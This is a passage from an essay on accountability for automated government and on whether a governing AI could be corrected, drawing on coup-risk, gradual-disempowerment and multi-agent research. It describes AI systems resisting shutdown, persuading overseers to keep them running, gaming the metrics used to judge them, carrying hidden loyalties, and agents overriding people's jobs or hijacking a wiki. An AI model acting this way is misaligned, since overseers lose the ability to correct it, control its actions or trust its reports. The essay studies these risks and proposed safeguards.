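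Sanctions are the least developed part of the law. Both the GDPR and the AI Act let each country decide how far regulators may fine public bodies, and neither provides for removing an official. Taxpayers, including the people an agency has harmed, pay for any fine on it, so personal consequences for officials still have to come from disciplinary boards, prosecutors, parliaments and voters.

### Which part of accountability failed

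Bovens's three parts did not fail together, and the weakest part differed from case to case:

| Case | Disclosure | Justification | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diella | Weak: its planned role in tenders remains unclear | Untested in procurement | Untested, though the law points to officials and the prime minister |
| Robodebt | Failed: officials kept legal advice from the public | Failed: claimants had to disprove the debt | Late, and light for individuals |
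| Dutch benefits | Failed: parents got blacked-out files | Failed: courts upheld the rule for years | The cabinet fell, but its leader soon returned |
| *Loomis* | Failed: the weights stayed secret | Partly worked: the judge gave other reasons | An appeal was possible, but hard to win without the weights |
| Exam grades | Mostly worked | Failed: students had little chance to contest the model | Quick, but fell on officials more than the minister |

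In all of these cases, it was still possible to work out who was responsible despite the software. The Australian inquiry named the officials who had ignored legal advice, and the Dutch one traced the all-or-nothing rule through the ministry, parliament and the courts. Bovens's problem of many hands slowed the inquiries, but it would have done so with paper files too. The fear that automation leaves nobody answerable is therefore exaggerated, at least for systems of this kind.

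The failure to justify decisions did the most damage. Both benefit agencies demanded proof from claimants when the agencies should have had to prove their own case, and neither had to defend its rule early on before a court willing to reject it. If the Australian department had been obliged to appeal against Carney's ruling or apply it to everyone, Robodebt might have ended in 2017. Such a duty would cost little, and it would protect people who cannot organise large protests.

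Sanctions came last in every case except the exam one, and they were uneven. This failure is more political than technological, but automation can make it worse by giving ministers something else to blame. Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, told schoolchildren that a "mutant algorithm" had nearly derailed their grades, although ministers had chosen to hold grades down and Ofqual had built the model to do it.

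The lawyers and statisticians on all the inquiries could analyse the decisions at least as well as the systems that had made them, an advantage that future inquiries may not have. For example, an investigator could redo Robodebt's calculation by hand.

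## Whether a single governing AI could be corrected or removed

If an AI planned a national economy better than any team of people could, an investigator could not redo its work to check it. Its overseers might miss a serious mistake, or notice it and be unable to stop it. Whether they could stop it would depend partly on who held power. The AI might resist correction, or it might obey a small group perfectly, in which case the group would be the obstacle. Citizens might also lose their influence slowly, without anyone planning it, because the government no longer needed them.

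These dangers need different remedies. An off switch helps if the AI disobeys, but not if the danger is the president who controls the switch. Neither a switch nor a new president would restore influence that citizens had lost over decades.

### Why rulers have needed other people

A ruler who ignores the constitution still needs people to carry out orders. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many soldiers held back, enough legislators got inside to vote against the decree, and Yoon lifted it within about six hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the next year, it partly credited the decree's defeat to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who did as little as they could.

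Officials and taxpayers have had similar power. Wolfgang Kapp took over Berlin with rebel troops in March 1920, but civil servants refused to work for him, workers went on strike, and the coup collapsed within a week. Charles I of England governed without Parliament for eleven years, but had to summon it in 1640 because he needed money for a war against the Scots.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states' dependence on their people may have done more than elections to make states serve them. States that needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers had reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictatorship needs police, which limits how badly it can treat the people it recruits them from.

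AI could weaken all of these limits. Software that assesses taxes or pays pensions does not go on strike, and armed drones would not refuse orders to use force outside a parliament. If most revenue came from taxes on AI companies, a government would lose less money when its citizens refused to pay theirs. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI surveillance might let a state break up protests before they put any pressure on it.

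The state would still depend on some people, because AI needs chips, electricity and repairs. But the technicians who provided these would be far fewer than the soldiers and officials AI had replaced, so a ruler could more easily pay or threaten them.

### How a small group could use AI to take power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, of the research organization Forethought, examine how a few people could seize power without broad support. They identify three main risks:

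- **Loyalty to a leader.** A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey that person rather than the law.
- **Hidden loyalty.** People inside an AI company could secretly train a system to serve them. If that system helped build later ones, it could pass the loyalty on, and a government that bought them might never know.
- **Exclusive access.** A company or agency with much stronger AI than anyone else could use it for strategy, cyberattacks or weapons design before others could respond.

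An AI-run government would make the first of these easier, because the leader would not have to build a loyal administration. Suppose AI agents already ran a country's tax collection, police dispatch and public broadcasting. A president who had lost an election but wanted to stay in office would once have needed thousands of people to cooperate, but might now only have to instruct the team that maintained the agents.

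A governing AI that accepts any change from whoever is in charge is easy to correct, but this also makes it dangerous, because those in charge can change it to keep themselves in power. The power to correct it therefore has to be shared among several institutions that can block one another. Davidson and colleagues recommend training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, having independent auditors look for hidden loyalties, and giving several bodies access to the strongest systems.

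This argument is extrapolated from the reasons past coups failed, not from any coup that used AI. Some of it also assumes systems far more capable than those of 2025. But a leader who wanted loyal software would need only AI good enough to do routine administrative and security work, not superhuman AI.

### How citizens could lose their leverage without a coup

Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower process that doesn't require a conspiracy. An agency that keeps a person involved in every decision will act more slowly than one that doesn't, and a country that insists on such involvement may fall behind its rivals. Each handover to AI can be sensible on its own, but together they could produce a government that works well and has little reason to respond to what people want.

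The closest existing example is the rentier state, whose government is funded mainly by a resource such as oil. Such a government can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and it depends less on ordinary taxpayers. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would be in a similar position. Elections could continue, but politicians might rely on AI to decide which laws to pass, draft them and interpret existing law, so voters could replace every minister without changing much.

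Some remedies could make the problem worse. If AI took most jobs, a government might pay everyone an income from AI profits. This would prevent poverty, but citizens would depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depended on them.

This outcome may not be inevitable. Norway has earned huge sums from oil since the 1970s and is still one of the world's most democratic countries. It was already a democracy when it found the oil, so strong institutions may survive when citizens lose financial leverage. But Norway also taxes its workers heavily and needs them as teachers, soldiers and officials, so its experience cannot show what would happen in a state that hardly needed its citizens.

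The prediction also depends on how far AI progresses. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while governments still needed people for much of their work, those people would keep some of their leverage.

Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a plausible, concrete plan for preventing gradual disempowerment. They would begin by measuring it, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how complex new laws have become. They also suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing AI revenue to pay for human participation. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more such limits cost, the harder companies and countries will try to get around them.

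Automated referendums might not keep a governing AI in check. Kulveit and colleagues think more direct democracy could leave the state more exposed to AI's influence on public opinion. A referendum result also has to be carried out, and in an AI-run government that would be done by the system the voters were trying to restrain.

### Rost's six tests

Rost examines what could go wrong even if no one plotted a coup and the AI tried to do its job. The case is the AI with a limited mandate described at the start. Rost applies six tests and holds that a proposal must pass all of them:

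| Test | What it asks | Result for an AI far more capable than its overseers |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Does the AI have a right to decide, and not only the ability to decide well? | Fails, and political theory has no answer yet |
| Accountability | Can anyone question it and impose consequences? | Fails, though technical progress might help |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Unsolved, and dependent on technical progress |
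| Non-domination | Can the people it governs effectively contest its decisions? | Fails, and political theory has no answer yet |
| Subsidiarity | Does it decide only what lower levels of government can't handle? | Fails, though better institutions might help |
| Resilience | Would government keep working if it broke down? | Fails, though better institutions might help |

Rost first applies the tests to human institutions. The example for corrigibility is the Roman dictator, whom the Republic appointed in an emergency for no more than six months. Cincinnatus took the office in 458 BC, dealt with the military crisis and resigned after sixteen days. He was not much more capable than the people around him, he cared about their opinion, and they could have punished him for staying. By 44 BC these restraints had weakened so much that Julius Caesar could become dictator for life, and only his assassination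 ended his rule.

Rost then asks why an AI that could overcome its restraints would accept them. The AI might value being corrected, but nobody knows how to guarantee that a very capable AI has the values its makers intended. Engineers might build barriers that would hold the AI however clever it was, but nobody has demonstrated any. Or the AI might be unable to get past the barriers, but Rost thinks this contradicts the assumption that it is very capable.

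An AI's skill at one task does not guarantee that it could resist being shut down. A chess program can beat every human player but has no way to stop someone from unplugging it. This comparison becomes less reassuring as the AI's job gets broader. A system that could govern well would need to understand institutions and people, and that understanding would help it persuade its overseers to leave it running.

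Rost also leaves open the possibility that an AI would accept correction because it had concluded that public trust helped it govern. People would then be safe only while the AI kept that view, and Pettit calls this kind of dependence domination.

### Hidden reasoning and reasoning nobody could follow

Whether people could correct a governing AI depends largely on whether its reasoning is merely hidden or is beyond what any human could follow. A law could have forced the maker of COMPAS to publish its formula. No law can currently reveal the full reasoning of today's AI models, because researchers can interpret only parts of what happens inside them. Better tools might eventually solve that problem.

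Tools would not help if people could not follow an AI's reasoning even with full access to it. Rost contrasts this with a judge's 200-page opinion, which is hard to read but can be understood with patience. Rost expects a far more capable AI to reason in ways that people can't follow, because its advantage would come from doing so. If engineers limited it to reasoning that people could follow, it would lose that advantage.

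In some fields, people may be able to check the work of an AI that governs better than they do. The AI might govern better simply because it had read every hospital's records and compared a billion possible budgets. Each step could be simple enough for a person to check, even if no one could check them all. People could then examine a random sample of the steps, or use a simple program to check the ones they couldn't get to.

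Checking an answer is also often easier than finding one. Perhaps nobody could work out the best exam timetable for 500 schools, but anyone can see whether a student has two exams at the same time. No similar check exists for a thirty-year economic plan. Rost accepts that if the AI's reasoning is only hidden, its lack of legitimacy becomes a technical problem that researchers might solve.

### When disclosure, justification and sanction fail together

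When a central bank discloses little, legislators can still question its head and later replace them. Rost argues that a very large capability gap between an AI and its overseers would remove this protection, because questioning and replacement both depend on the overseers' ability to judge the system's work.

Suppose an AI runs a country's pension system and publishes ten million pages of analysis that tell legislators almost nothing. When they ask why contributions have risen, it gives a persuasive answer, but they cannot tell whether it is correct. They consider replacing it, but they have no good basis for a sanction because they don't know whether it has done anything wrong.

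The legislators would struggle to judge the AI by its results, because its policies would have changed the whole economy, leaving no easy way to tell what would have happened without them. The AI could also predict how people were going to measure its success, and influence the figures. Eventually, it might be the only one able to tell whether a statistic still measured what people cared about. This is a serious problem for the argument from results, and for Raz's account of authority, which requires that people can judge an authority's record.

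Part of Rost's conclusion, that the usual safeguards fail when the capability gap is "radical", is true by definition. Rost calls a gap radical when overseers can no longer evaluate the AI well enough for those safeguards to work. Whether greater ability would create such a gap, and on which subjects, is an empirical question, and the analysis contains no measurements.

Sanction also requires less understanding than disclosure and justification do. Voters often remove a government without knowing much about economics, and a legislature could likewise switch off an AI because it no longer trusted the system. The legislature would sometimes remove a good system, but it would still be in control. Rost agrees that sanction is the easiest part to preserve, as long as the AI cannot evade it.

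Rost also answers the objection that the conclusion was fixed in advance because the tests come from theories about human rulers and the AI is by definition beyond human understanding. Rost replies that the tests aren't rigged, because human institutions do well on some and badly on others. This shows that the tests can distinguish between human institutions, but not that they are the right standards for an AI. Rost replies more convincingly to people who care only about results, arguing that they too need a way to measure those results that doesn't depend on the AI.

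### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

Overseers who cannot judge an AI themselves might use other AI systems to review it. Suppose five reviewers each miss 10% of its errors. If they miss errors independently, the chance that all five miss a given error is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If the reviewers are copies of one model, they may all miss the same errors, in which case one error in ten still gets through.

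Even partly shared weaknesses remove most of the benefit. If half of what each reviewer misses comes from a blind spot common to all of them, about one error in 20 gets past all five. Adding a hundred more reviewers with the same blind spot would make almost no difference.

Models from different companies make the same mistakes more often than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence followed from another, and counted the majority answer of 100 people as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, while independent errors would have produced less than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

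A standard formula estimates how many independent judges such a panel is worth:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Here *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the result is about 2.2. Adding more similar models to the panel could never raise it above 1/*r*, or about 2.6. Human judges also shared errors, but much less, and their result on the same questions was 5.8.

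Newer models also tend to make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to pick the better of two answers. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as expected if their errors were independent. The three models were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Models from different companies shared errors about as much as different models from Google did. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) instead found that errors were more correlated among models from the same developer. It also found more correlation among more accurate models, so the best reviewers may be the least independent.

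Weaker models could help because they tend to make different mistakes. Adding five small models to six leading ones made the panel equivalent to about 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. But the small models were wrong more often. The mixed panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI models alone on the main set of questions, but more accurate on a second set, about safety. All of these tests used short questions with known answers, which reviewers of a national budget would not have.

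### Rival systems as a check on power

Rival AI systems can also prevent any one owner from controlling everything, even if they make the same mistakes. If separate organizations controlled the AI that counted votes and the AI that ran the police, a president would have to win over both to stay in office illegally. Rost assumes a single AI for simplicity, but accepts that several systems with different goals might reduce the problems of domination and resilience.

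A single system can sometimes catch mistakes without dividing power. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that combining many algorithms can produce one that performs at least as well as they did separately, and often better. A government could use such a combination to make more accurate decisions, but whoever ran it could change every decision at once.

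Some proposals would build this division into the constitution. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) treats certain AI systems as a fourth holder of power, beside the people, the state and businesses, and proposes checks and balances among all four. It argues that AI now shapes decisions as large institutions do, but does not claim that AI is a person. The comparison is useful as long as it doesn't distract from the owners, because two AI systems would not check each other if the same company could retrain both.

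Rivals can also cooperate, or produce a bad result that none of them intended. Shen, Zhu and colleagues warn in *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) that a group of AI agents can act against people's intentions even when developers have trained each member not to. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, people may be unable to correct a group even if they can correct each of its members. For example, each agent in a ministry might stop when told to, but the others might restart its work because their instructions are to keep the service running.

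### One agent for everyone or one for each person

Dividing power among many systems can also produce worse decisions. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one AI agent that served everybody with teams in which each person had their own agent. Its 77 scenarios covered four simulated settings, where people shared a computing budget, a queue for software changes, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking. No one could get everything they wanted, so the agents had to compromise.

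The shared agent produced better group outcomes in all four settings. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, it achieved 64% of the best possible result for the computing budget, compared with 30% for personal agents that could message one another. In group orders and bookings, it fulfilled one person's special request, such as ordering only a side dish, about twice as often as the personal agents did. Personal agents often failed to act in large teams, or placed the order before reading the other agents' messages.

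Fairly simple rules closed much of the gap, which limits how far these results support a single governing AI. For the computing budget, teams of four and eight outperformed the shared agent when a lead agent ranked jobs by value, although the largest teams still fell short. In the clinic, clearer instructions about urgent patients raised the personal agents' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%. The shared agent scored 84.3% without those instructions and might have improved with them too. In group orders, a lead agent barely helped, but it did help to block the purchase until the agent had read its messages.

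The experiments also left out the hardest part of government, deciding what is worth most when citizens disagree. The researchers set the value of each computing job. Some models' agents canceled or shrank other people's jobs without permission, about four to seven times per run, and those runs usually scored higher. A government that aimed only to maximize its total score would have the same reason to override people. No user in the simulations needed to remove the shared agent, so the results do not show that a single governing AI would be safe.

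A country could get some of the benefit of coordination without giving one system permanent control. Citizens or agencies could keep separate agents and appoint a lead for a particular task, as the best teams in the computing experiment did. They would have the power to dismiss the lead afterward.

### Mandates that expire

Rost's limited case includes periodic renewal, and it matters whether the mandate ends by default. If it continues until somebody votes to end it, critics have to prove that the AI has failed, which they may not be able to do. With automatic expiry, the AI's supporters have to persuade the legislature to renew it. That would help even when legislators could not follow the AI's reasoning, since they could let the mandate lapse if they were not convinced.

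Letting an AI's mandate expire works only if the country can manage without the system. Suppose an AI had set hospital budgets for ten years and the ministry had dismissed its planners. Legislators could still switch it off, but patients might die while the ministry learned to do the job again. Most legislators would renew the mandate, whatever they thought of the AI. The government could avoid this by keeping enough trained staff and having them set the budget without AI for one month each year. These drills would be expensive, so a government that wanted to save money would be tempted to drop them.

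A limited mandate may also grow, and Rost describes three ways. Legislatures might give the AI authority over new subjects because it had handled the old ones well. The AI might exceed its mandate in a crisis and get approval afterward because it had helped. The limits might be unclear from the start, since an AI responsible for preventing epidemics could find reasons to regulate travel, housing and farming. Rost suggests constitutional limits that are hard to change, crisis rules written in advance, and an independent body to settle disputes about the mandate.

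A warning procedure in the European Union shows how much such limits depend on other institutions having power. National parliaments can object that a proposed EU law deals with something countries should decide for themselves. If enough of them do, the European Commission must reconsider but may go ahead anyway. In 2012, the Commission withdrew a proposal on the right to strike after twelve parliaments objected, but it said it did so because national governments did not support the proposal, not because it accepted their objections. If an AI could ignore objections in the same way, people would need some other means of stopping it.

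Caputo notes that once someone has identified a problem in an algorithm, its operators may be able to correct it in a way that might not be possible with people. Engineers could update 10,000 copies of a program overnight, while a ministry with 10,000 prejudiced officials may need a generation to change. A large capability gap between the AI and its overseers would undermine this advantage by making problems harder to find.

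### AI that obeys the law

Another safeguard would give AI some of a soldier's ability to refuse orders. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose designing AI agents to refuse orders that would break important laws, even orders from the person they work for. They are especially concerned about "AI henchmen", loyal agents that would commit crimes for their employer's benefit and would not be deterred by prison. They argue that the rule matters most in government, where an agent could help officials violate people's rights.

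Such an AI would refuse to arrest opposition legislators without legal grounds or to delete valid votes. These refusals would address the risk that Davidson and colleagues see in systems loyal to one leader, provided that the leader couldn't retrain the systems. They would protect less against hidden loyalty, because a system could obey the law in every test and break it only when its secret owner signalled it to.

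Requiring the AI to obey the law also protects people only as well as the law does. A leader with a majority in parliament could legally postpone an election or weaken the courts, and the AI would help where some human officials might refuse. Someone would also have to decide what the law means in unclear cases. If the AI did, it would take over part of the courts' work, so it should have to follow their rulings and stop when a judge ordered it to.

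### Whether current systems accept limits

AI agents do not yet respect the limits people set reliably enough for any of these safeguards to depend on their obedience. Paliskara and colleagues cite two cases of serious harm that became public in 2026. OpenAI disclosed one, an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. In the other, OpenAI agents hijacked a public wiki, and the hijacking stayed secret for weeks.

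These cases are weak evidence about a future governing AI. People did find out what had happened, and an agent can exceed its task without resisting shutdown. The agents were also much less capable than the system Rost has in mind, and they held no public office. But the delay in the wiki case matters for government, because a legislature can't remove an AI over an incident it doesn't know about.
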